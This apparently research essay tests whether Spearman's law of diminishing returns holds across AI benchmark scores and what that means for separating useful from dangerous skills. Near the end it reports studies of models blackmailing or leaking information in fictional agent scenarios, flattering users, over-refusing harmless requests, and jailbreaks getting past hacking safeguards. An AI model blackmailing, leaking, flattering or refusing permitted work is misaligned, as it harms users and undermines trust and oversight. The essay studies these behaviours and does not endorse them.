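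Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own table of benchmark correlations, whose median is 0.73. One benchmark in the table covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models spread over that many years rank in a similar order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, and the order of models released that close together can vary from one benchmark to another.

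*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) gives coding scores (SWE-bench Verified) and science scores (GPQA Diamond) for 34 recent models from ten developers. The two scores correlate at 0.72.

Splitting these models at a coding score of 74 gives two groups of 17:

| | Weaker coders | Stronger coders |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of coding and science | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Standard deviation of coding scores | 15.5 points | 2.1 points |
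| Science points gained per coding point | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Spread of science scores around the line | 11.1 points | 5.2 points |

Only the correlation in the first row appears to fit Spearman's law. If stronger models depended less on general ability, their science scores should rise more slowly with their coding scores or scatter more widely around the line. Instead, the slope is slightly steeper and the scatter is half as large. The correlation is low because the models that are stronger at coding have very similar coding scores.

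This doesn't show that the opposite of the law is true. The slope among the stronger coders has a standard error of about 0.6, so it could be zero or twice as steep as it appears. Scores near the top of the science test also have less room to vary. The difference between the correlations of 0.51 and 0.21 could be due to chance in groups of 17, but a researcher who looked only at those correlations could mistake them for evidence of the law.

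Other figures from the same source show little sign of a collapse in the correlations. Among nine leading models that also had scores on Humanity's Last Exam, the three benchmarks correlated at 0.73 on average. Adding five models released in April 2026, most of them very strong, raised the correlation between coding and science scores from 0.72 to 0.75.

### Saturated benchmarks

Among the five best coding models in Amin's data, coding scores differ by only 1.3 points and science scores by 9.1. On a test with 500 tasks, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a gap of 1.3 points can easily be luck. Once a benchmark stops separating strong models, its scores can't correlate with anything among them, even if the models still differ in the skill it was meant to measure.

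Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how common this is. They call a benchmark saturated if its best models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone has reached. To measure saturation, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, and then calculate

saturation index = e^(−(gap/standard error)²)

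The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its error. Of the 60 language benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study classes as high saturation.

This count depends heavily on how the index treats the number of questions in a test. Tests range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, so Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of that number to stop the largest tests from dominating. Suppose the best model scores 92% on a test with 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 90%. The index is 0.93 (very high saturation) with the square root, but 0.09 (low) with the full number. When the researchers used the full number for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same category, though the ranking from least to most saturated hardly changed.

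High saturation was more common among benchmarks more than five years old (55%) than among those less than two years old (43%), although the trend with age was not statistically significant. Tests with more questions were less saturated, partly because the saturation measure depends on the standard error, which shrinks as questions are added.

The result of a test of Spearman's law depends on which benchmarks a researcher keeps. As in studies of people, easy tests make the general factor appear to weaken with ability, and very hard ones make it appear to strengthen. A battery that combines the two could show weakening, strengthening or no clear change.

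Krakauer's results may contain an example. In an analysis of five benchmarks, HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, had about the same weight on the first component as the others (0.45). In an analysis of six, for which only nine models had complete scores, its weight was 0.20. Krakauer suggests that models had begun to leave procedural work to tools such as code interpreters, which freed their own capacity for other problems. But these benchmarks measure what models can do without tools. A simpler explanation seems to be that the models no longer differed much in their HumanEval scores.

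Strong models can still be measured well overall despite saturation. *The Price of Intelligence* placed models on a single scale using many benchmarks, and the typical standard error was 0.084 for the most capable fifth and 0.187 for the least capable fifth. Contrary to the paper's prediction, estimates were not least precise for the best models, because developers and leaderboards test leading models on more benchmarks.

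Using more benchmarks per model improves the estimate of general capability but doesn't restore the missing differences on any one test. The same study found too few models with scores on the same benchmarks to factor-analyze the correlations that remained after removing the general scale. Such data are therefore good for ranking models but can't show whether the remaining differences grow with capability.

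### Related models counted as independent

Statistical tests of a correlation assume that each test taker is a separate draw from the population, which variants of one model are not.

Amin's list includes GPT-5.4 at two settings. Both have a coding score of 77.2, but the science score is 84.2 at the standard setting and 92.0 at the highest. The two entries share every parameter and differ only in how much computing power the model used to answer, but they make coding and science scores look less closely related.

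Zhu's results show how much such decisions can matter. Limiting each base model to one entry removed only 7 of the 96 entries, but the leading factor's share of common variance rose from 74.5% to 90.2%. Since such a small difference in the sample can change the share by almost 16 points, a similar change between two periods is hard to trust.

A simple formula shows how related entries reduce the information in a sample. If n entries come in families of m, and members of a family correlate at c, then

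effective number of entries = n/(1 + (m − 1)c)

One hundred entries in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.7 within families, provide about as much information as 14 independent entries. Researchers who treated all 100 as independent would get a margin of error that is far too narrow.

Keeping one entry for each base model helps, but researchers still have to decide which entry to use. Epoch AI combined each model's reasoning settings and took the highest score on each benchmark. This is a reasonable way to measure a model's best performance, but the resulting set of scores may not match any single setting that a user could choose.

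Models from the same developer also resemble one another, and Anthropic and OpenAI account for 18 of Amin's 34 entries. Amin found that the relationship between coding and science scores differs between developers. Each extra coding point was associated with 1.15 extra science points among Google's models but only 0.23 among DeepSeek's.

Amin interprets these slopes as measuring how well a developer's training recipe works, but Google's slope is based on five models and DeepSeek's on four. Without Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google's slope drops to 0.57, close to the 0.51 for all 34 models. The developers may well differ, but probably by less than fivefold.

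If the strongest models come from two or three developers with different priorities, their scores on different benchmarks could correlate less strongly for that reason alone. A sample of weaker models from dozens of developers would not be a fair comparison.

### Benchmarks that developers train towards

Developers can prepare their models for the benchmarks that customers and journalists look at. This preparation makes the general factor look stronger if the richest developers do more of it for every benchmark, and weaker if developers specialise in different benchmarks.

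Test questions can leak into training data, and Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers also learn the format and style of a fixed test by repeatedly working towards it. They found no clear difference in saturation between public tests and those with hidden questions. But only four of their 60 benchmarks had hidden questions, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit from secrecy.

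Training towards benchmarks probably changes with capability, which makes Spearman's law harder to test in AI models. The companies with the best models have the most money to spend on specialised training data and the most to gain from a higher score. A weaker general factor among their models could reflect this spending and might not appear on tasks that nobody had trained for.

### Specialisation on a public leaderboard

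A much larger dataset gives a more direct look at whether developers' models are becoming more specialised. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) analysed ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations on LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, between March 2024 and September 2026. The analysis used eight categories of request, including coding, mathematics, creative writing and following instructions.

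For each developer's highest-rated model, they split the rating in each category into parts:

rating = overall average + developer's general strength + category's general level + remainder

The remainders show where a developer is stronger or weaker than expected from its general level. Their combined size measures specialisation, much as specific variance does in studies of people.

As models improved, specialisation grew at first and then shrank. It should have kept growing if more capable models had larger specific strengths and weaknesses. The pattern was the same in the full set and among 14 developers with models in every quarter, so the arrival of new developers does not explain it.

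Some differences between developers persisted. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the remainder had the same sign in every quarter. For example, Anthropic's models were always weaker than expected in the English category, and Cohere's were always stronger than expected in creative writing. If the signs were random and independent, even one such combination would be unlikely over eleven quarters. The quarters aren't fully independent, because a developer's best model can stay the same for months, but 29 combinations are still too many to plausibly be due to chance.

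At the same time, developers worked on their weak spots. For every 10 points a developer trailed the leader in a category, its next release improved by about 4.8 points more in that category. This relationship held for ten of the twelve developers with enough releases to study, and measurement error alone did not seem to explain it. This could be why specialisation eventually declined, though Raman and colleagues caution that their data can't establish causes.

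The decline is evidence against the version of the law in which specific variance grows with ability. It doesn't show whether correlations between categories fell, because the differences in general strength also shrank. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top-ranked model and the tenth narrowed by 53%, and the gap between the top-ranked model and the fiftieth narrowed by 66%.

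Suppose general strength initially accounts for 80% of the variance in a category. If the spread in general strength then halves while specialisation falls by only a fifth, general strength's share of the variance drops to 61%. Correlations between categories would fall even though every developer had become less specialised.

The leaderboard also has limits as a test of the law. Voters may struggle to tell two excellent answers apart, which would shrink all the differences between strong models. The categories overlap, since a single request can be in English, difficult and about coding. A strength that all developers share is counted as part of the category's general level, so the measure can't detect a skew common to every model.

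### What a sound test would need

A better test would analyze answers to individual questions instead of total scores, as some studies of people do. Researchers could then see which questions still distinguish strong models from one another, and could compare models that answered different questions.

*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, a small Stanford course project by Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, tested 29 models on 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam and dropped 85 that no model answered correctly. The remaining questions measured models of middling ability most precisely. Precision fell sharply for the strongest models, even though models answered the average question correctly only 17% of the time.

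They also concluded that a single factor accounts for 99.8% of the common variance. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because they calculated it from a model with only one factor, using a formula whose result approaches 100% as questions are added. With 428 questions, even a modest loading of 0.3 on each would give about 98%. Stronger evidence for a single factor is that, once they removed the general factor, questions from the same subject were no more closely related than questions from different subjects. They had too few models (29) to run a confirmatory factor analysis, and they did not compare strong models with weak ones.

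To test the law, researchers would need questions at many levels of difficulty in every skill, so that each model, weak or strong, can be measured mainly with questions it gets right about half the time. All models should answer some of the same questions, to keep the scales comparable. The questions should also be new, since a hard question is no longer hard for a model that has been trained on it.

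The sample should contain one entry for each base model, tested at a fixed reasoning setting. Researchers should calculate margins of error by resampling whole developers or model families, so that near-copies do not count as separate evidence. The models should also have come out at about the same time, so that differences in ability are not confused with differences between eras of training.

The analysis would then let the effect of general ability bend, as in the nonlinear models for people:

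log-odds of a correct answer = a × g + b × g² + specific ability − difficulty

Either a negative b across most skills or greater variance in specific ability at higher g would support the law, so the analysis should allow for both.

A curve shared by every skill can also be an artifact of the scale chosen for g. Psychologists often deal with this by assuming that ability follows a bell curve, which is reasonable for a large random sample of people. It is much less reasonable for a list of commercial AI models, so researchers would have to check whether their results hold under other assumptions.

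The number of models needed depends on the size of the bend. If g were known exactly and did follow a bell curve, the standard error of b for a test score with n models would be

√(specific variance/(2n))

With a specific variance of 0.21, which matches the average correlation in Zhu's data, an 80% chance of detecting a bend requires these numbers of models:

| Size of the bend (b) | Comparable result in people | Independent models needed |
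|---|---|---|
| −0.046 | Pooled estimate for German children | about 390 |
| −0.12 | Fifth-grade mathematics in the United States | about 57 |

These are minimum figures, since researchers can only estimate g. They are lower than the 1,450 people suggested for human studies mainly because AI benchmarks depend more strongly on the general factor. Zhu's 89 base models might be enough to detect a large bend but are probably too few to detect one as slight as the German estimate.

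Researchers should run the same analysis on simulated AI models that have the same tests, release dates and families as the real ones, but whose general factor is equally strong at every level of capability. If the general factor still appears to weaken in the simulated data, the test design is producing the effect.

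## Whether a weaker general factor would leave more room for skewed AI profiles

If the general factor weakens as AI models improve, developers may find it easier to build models with skewed profiles. But a weaker correlation between two skills doesn't necessarily mean larger gaps between them. The correlations also describe only the models that companies chose to release, not all the models they could have built.

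### Why skew matters for safety

Some AI safety researchers want models to become good at skills that help with safety before they become good at dangerous ones. For example, a model that could spot hidden flaws in another model's code but knew little about pathogens would be useful and fairly safe. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) calls technical improvements "differential safety progress" when they raise safety more than they raise a model's other properties. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes the related goal of "capability shaping", reducing unwanted skills without harming the rest.

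A strong general factor seems to limit both. If models that are good at one thing are good at everything, a model good enough to help with safety will also be good enough to be dangerous. Spearman's law appears to offer a way out, through an argument with four premises:

1. General ability links skills less strongly in more able people.
2. Whatever causes this in people also operates in AI models.
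3. Correlations across AI models limit the profiles that developers can build.
4. The skills that come apart include the ones that developers want to separate.

If all four were true, developers would have more room for skewed profiles as their models improved.

### How large a gap a correlation allows

Take two skills, each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, that correlate at r across models. The variance of the gap between them is 1 + 1 − 2r, so

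standard deviation of the gap = √(2(1 − r))

If the gaps follow a bell curve, this gives the share of models in which a chosen skill leads the other by a given amount:

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the gap | Lead of at least 1 standard deviation | Lead of at least 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 1% | 0.0004% |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 6% | 0.08% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 16% | 2% |

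The average correlation in Zhu's leaderboard data was 0.79, close to the middle row.

A lead alone isn't enough, because a model that is bad at the useful skill and even worse at the dangerous one also has a lead. A developer might want a model that is two standard deviations above average at the useful skill and no better than average at the dangerous one. Of the models that meet the first requirement, about 0.002% also meet the second if the correlation between the two skills is 0.9, compared with 0.4% at 0.8 and 12% at 0.5.

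These percentages can mislead when the models are close in general ability. Suppose that across all models, general ability contributes 0.8 to the variance of each skill and specific ability contributes 0.2, so the skills correlate at 0.8. Among the best models, general ability varies less and contributes only 0.2, while specific ability still contributes 0.2. The correlation falls to 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, and the share of models with a lead of one standard deviation rises from 6% to 16%, even though specific ability varies no more than before.

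But no model has become more skewed. The standard deviation among the best models is only 0.63 on the original scale, so a smaller lead now counts as one standard deviation. The share that lead by one original standard deviation is still 6%.

In Amin's data, the correlation between coding and science scores was 0.51 among the weaker coders and 0.21 among the stronger ones. By the formula, that drop widens the typical gap between the two scores from 1.0 to 1.3 standard deviations. In points, however, the standard deviation of the gap shrank from about 14 to 5.

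Ranks have the same problem. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLE*, tested 304 models on Chinese-language tasks and ranked them with different weights on general, professional and reasoning skills. Models moved by 11.4 places, compared with about five on older benchmarks, and the researchers conclude that modern models are highly specialised. That conclusion seems too strong, because 11.4 places is less than 4% of the list and models with nearly equal scores can swap places after a very small change.

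### Whether the human law implies larger gaps

The human evidence supports a weaker version of the law than the argument for more skewed profiles requires. It mostly shows that g loadings fall as ability rises, not that specific variance grows. If the loadings of two skills fall equally, the gap between the skills doesn't widen.

A defender of the argument could reply that loadings fall faster for some skills than for others. On the earlier estimates for American fifth-graders, a child two standard deviations above average g is expected to score 1.66 points higher in reading than a child of average g, but only 1.20 points higher in mathematics. General ability would then produce a skew without any specific talent.

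This reply supports a smaller claim than the original. Every child with the same g would have the same expected skew, and nobody would have chosen its direction. The skew might also be a product of the scoring scales. A developer who relied on the same effect would have to hope that the dangerous skills were the ones that levelled off.

### Bottlenecks in AI models

AI models could have a shared bottleneck like the one in process overlap theory, where weak executive processes hold down scores on every kind of test. A model that loses track of long tasks will fail at them whether they involve accounting or chemistry. Once developers fix this, existing differences between its knowledge of accounting and its knowledge of chemistry could start to affect its scores.

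Even the format of an answer can be a bottleneck, because a model that knows the answer but writes it in the wrong form gets no credit. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared its model rankings with those from an earlier project that had first shown models some example answers. The rankings correlated at 0.25 on four benchmarks that required exact wording and at 0.74 on ten others. These figures are very rough because the comparison covered three models.

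However, most of the correlation between AI skills may come from training compute. Ren and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.97 between general capability and training compute among base models, which have not yet had the extra training that turns them into chatbots. Compute is more like Spearman's mental energy than an executive process, and it shares mental energy's weakness as an explanation of the law. Nothing suggests that the effect of compute should run out sooner than the effect of good training data for one skill.

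Developers also decide which skills to pay for, much like the process investment theory describes. On that account, capable models would have more separate skills only if the developers with the most money chose to specialise. LM Arena ratings gave this idea limited support, because specialisation grew at first and then shrank.

People and AI models could show the same pattern for different reasons. If a bottleneck limits many skills and better models overcome it, the general factor could be weaker among those models on tests that are hard enough. The human law makes this worth testing, but it isn't much evidence that AI models have such a bottleneck.

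Researchers could test for a weaker general factor more directly in AI models than in people, by running the same model with different amounts of reasoning time and checking whether its scores spread apart. As described earlier, more reasoning raised GPT-5.4's science score but not its coding score. Two tests of one model can't settle the question, especially since leading models barely differ on that coding test, but repeating the comparison across many models and skills would be fairly cheap.

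### What developers release and what they could build

Correlations between skills across released models reflect what developers wanted to sell. Expensive cars tend to be both fast and comfortable because their buyers want both, but an engineer could build a fast, uncomfortable car. If only customer demand links AI skills, as in Epoch AI's "contingent" world, those skills will look harder to separate than they are.

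Rathi and Radford show that developers can separate at least some skills that normally go together. They tried to stop models from learning medicine while keeping related knowledge such as biology. They used a classifier to identify medical tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, and prevented the models from learning from them. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

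The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents instead of single tokens had a much smaller effect, equivalent to about a thirtyfold loss of compute. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but did not do noticeably worse on questions about biology, other sciences or non-scientific subjects. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew.

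This is strong evidence against treating a correlation as a limit on what developers can build. Medical and biological knowledge probably correlate closely across ordinary models, but only because their developers don't filter the training text this way. However, more aggressive filtering also made the models worse at predicting biology papers.

The models were also tiny by current standards, and medicine stood in for dangerous skills. A much stronger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from related subjects or look it up. Filtering is probably better at removing facts than general skills such as planning, which a model can learn from almost any text.

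Anthropic tried something similar with a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. During training, the company experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cybersecurity skills. Opus 4.7 did better than its predecessor on a range of benchmarks, but its cybersecurity skills ended up about the same, according to the blogger thezvi in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. This is a real but modest skew, and it's hard to tell how much the experiments contributed without a version trained in the usual way.

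AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot also reduced the offensive hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its most capable open-weight model. Since anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, this skew will last only if those skills are hard to restore. Rathi and Radford found that filtering was ten times as resistant to such retraining as a leading method for removing skills after training.

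*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise finds some progress in selectively reducing hazardous capabilities. It warns that current methods for making a trained model unlearn a skill also remove some of that skill's good uses, and that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities aren't always reliable or competitive in practice.

Correlations across released models can also make skills look easier to separate than they are. Random error in scores and preparing different models for different benchmarks both lower correlations. A developer who tried to improve one skill more than the other on real work could find that both improve together.

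Combining models is another option. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, gave 21 models the questions from 16 benchmarks and found that different models got different questions right. Choosing the model most likely to answer each question correctly would reduce errors by an average of 54% compared with the best single model, after correcting for lucky answers. The reduction ranged from 14% on a benchmark of command-line tasks to 86% on a set of short programming problems.

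Even models with similar total scores have different strengths. But choosing the best model for each question requires knowing in advance which one will succeed, and differences between single questions are much finer than the difference between, say, chemistry and computer security. A company could build a skewed system by sending each request to a suitable model and leaving out models with dangerous skills, as long as the remaining models were good enough at everything else.

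### Guessing as a skill or a disposition

Current models differ enormously in how often they guess when they don't know something. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in areas such as law, health and software, and lets models decline to answer. For each model it reports

guessing rate = wrong answers/(wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, Artificial Analysis reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

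Suppose two models each answer 60% of the questions correctly. If one guesses on 4% of the rest and the other on 59%, the first gets about 2% of all questions wrong and the second about 24%. Someone relying on these models would notice the difference, even though both have equal knowledge.

This very skewed profile may not reflect a difference in skill. A model that declined every question would have a perfect guessing rate without knowing anything. In August 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis found was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. It probably declines very readily, since such a small model is unlikely to understand the limits of its knowledge better than all the leading models do.

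Knowledge and guessing also vary somewhat separately among leading models. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Anthropic's models did well mainly because they guessed less, while OpenAI's and xAI's did well mainly because they knew more. In the October 2026 results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, which subtracts points for wrong answers.

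Good behaviour on this test still takes some skill, because a model has to judge how likely it is to be right. It also has to decide how sure it needs to be before answering, and that threshold is a disposition developers can train. The guessing rate depends on both, so it can't show which one differs between two models.

Measures of calibration come closer to isolating the judgement. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, also rewards accuracy. For answers given with confidence c, of which a share p are correct, it equals

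(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

where a lower score is better. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second looks much worse because it knows less.

Ren and colleagues found that, across language models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with Brier scores but 0.20 with a measure of calibration alone. Calibration error was also 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, so the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot seems to affect calibration. Developers can therefore change how a model expresses uncertainty without greatly changing how much it knows. The range from 4% to 59% is good evidence that capable models can differ widely in their dispositions, but poor evidence that they can differ widely in their skills.

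### Safety measures that track general capability

The distinction between skills and dispositions also helps explain which safety measures rise with capability. Ren and colleagues scored 26 chat models for general capability, using the first principal component of twelve benchmarks. They then correlated these scores with results on safety benchmarks, where higher meant safer. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in general capability as progress in safety.

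| Safety measure | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| Lacking hazardous knowledge of biology | −0.88 |

The two measures with high positive correlations mostly test a model's knowledge. The last row also concerns knowledge, but models with less knowledge get safer scores, so safety falls as capability rises. Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and not flattering users depend more on how a model tends to behave. Ren and colleagues suggest a similar distinction but warn against relying on it without measuring each benchmark's correlation.

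These models date from 2024 or earlier, and later studies have found more mixed results. Desai and colleagues tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and focused on the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The main findings were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

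The researchers also found that some tests have misleading names. BBQ, a popular test of bias, includes questions such as which of two people is strong when the text gives no information about their strength. A model can fail because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. A benchmark's format was also a better predictor of which other benchmarks it correlated with than the subject it was supposed to measure. Skills that seem distinct may therefore differ only in how researchers test them.

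Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. As with guessing, developers can raise a model's score for refusing harmful requests by making it more cautious, even if it gets no better at telling them from harmless ones.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found the same conflict among 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained only 47% of the variance, while three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness (a correlation of 0.01) but was related to contextual harm (0.65). A developer can therefore build a model that is strict but not especially truthful, or the reverse. The study didn't measure general capability, so it can't show whether these factors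 become less correlated in more capable models.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison. It measured capability with tests of academic and scientific knowledge and compared it with how models behaved as agents. In one set of fictional scenarios where models could blackmail someone or leak information, Mistral Large did so in 85% of its decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%.

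| Outcome | First group (20 or 21 models) | Larger group (40 or 41 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Completing customer-service tasks | 0.60 | not measured |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 | 0.34 |

In the first group, more capable models completed more tasks but were more likely to blackmail or leak. The link between capability and these harmful actions mostly disappeared when the researchers added newer models, although the change was small enough to be due to chance.

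A model's developer seemed to matter more than its capability. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety averaged −0.14 for blackmail and leaks and +0.26 for jailbreaks. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the variation in rankings for blackmail and leaks and more than half for jailbreaks. Some developers had only three or four models in the data, and the knowledge tests may have missed other kinds of capability. Still, the results suggest that companies can make models of similar ability behave quite differently.

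The study also shows that correlations from small samples can mislead, a problem that applies to Krakauer's groups of three to eight models as well. Two of the safety tests correlated at −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but at 0.02 across 18 models. A quarter of randomly chosen groups of seven would show a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Low ability can also make a model look safe. One of the tests, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, so a model that tries to do harm and fails gets a safe score. As its skills improve, its score could get worse even if it is no more willing to do harm. To tell whether a model is unwilling or merely unable to do harm, a developer would have to count attempts as well as successes.

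### Skills that help both attackers and defenders

Even if skills become less correlated in stronger models, the ones that matter for safety may stay correlated. Finding a flaw in software is the first step in both attacking it and repairing it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, describes this as a central dilemma in AI security, because the same tools can help defenders and attackers.

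In the earlier example, general ability becomes less variable and the correlation between two unrelated skills drops from 0.8 to 0.5. If attack and defence also share most of their specific variance, say 0.15 out of 0.20, because both depend on knowledge of computer security, their correlation would fall only from 0.95 to 0.88. Fewer than one model in a thousand would then be better at defence than at attack by at least one standard deviation on the original scale.

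Developers can also limit what users can do with a skill instead of removing it. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with safeguards that detect and block requests for high-risk hacking, and invited security professionals to apply for access for legitimate uses. Most users then get a skewed product, even if the underlying model isn't skewed. This works only as well as the safeguards do, though, and Rathi and Radford note that attackers have found ways around such defences that require few resources.

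Weaker correlations between skills could equally produce models whose dangerous skills are ahead of their useful ones. The gap formula is symmetrical, so if 16% of models have a useful skill well ahead of a dangerous one, another 16% have the dangerous skill well ahead. Spearman's law gives no reason to expect the safer profile to be more common, and commercial incentives might even favour the dangerous one, since companies compete to improve coding and long computer tasks, and both can help with hacking.

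Having many developers increases the risk, because one badly skewed model may be enough to cause harm. With 20 independent models, the chance that at least one has a dangerous skill leading another skill by a standard deviation is about 23% if the correlation between the two skills is 0.9, 69% if it is 0.8 and 97% if it is 0.5. Real models aren't independent, so the chances would be lower, but they would still rise as the correlation fell.

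A strong general factor also helps safety by making dangerous skills easier to predict. If a dangerous skill correlates at 0.9 with general capability, a prediction from general capability has a typical error of √(1 − 0.9²), or 0.44 standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.5, the error is 0.87, almost as large as the error of 1 without any information about general capability. Evaluators would then have to test each dangerous skill separately, even in models that seem unremarkable overall.
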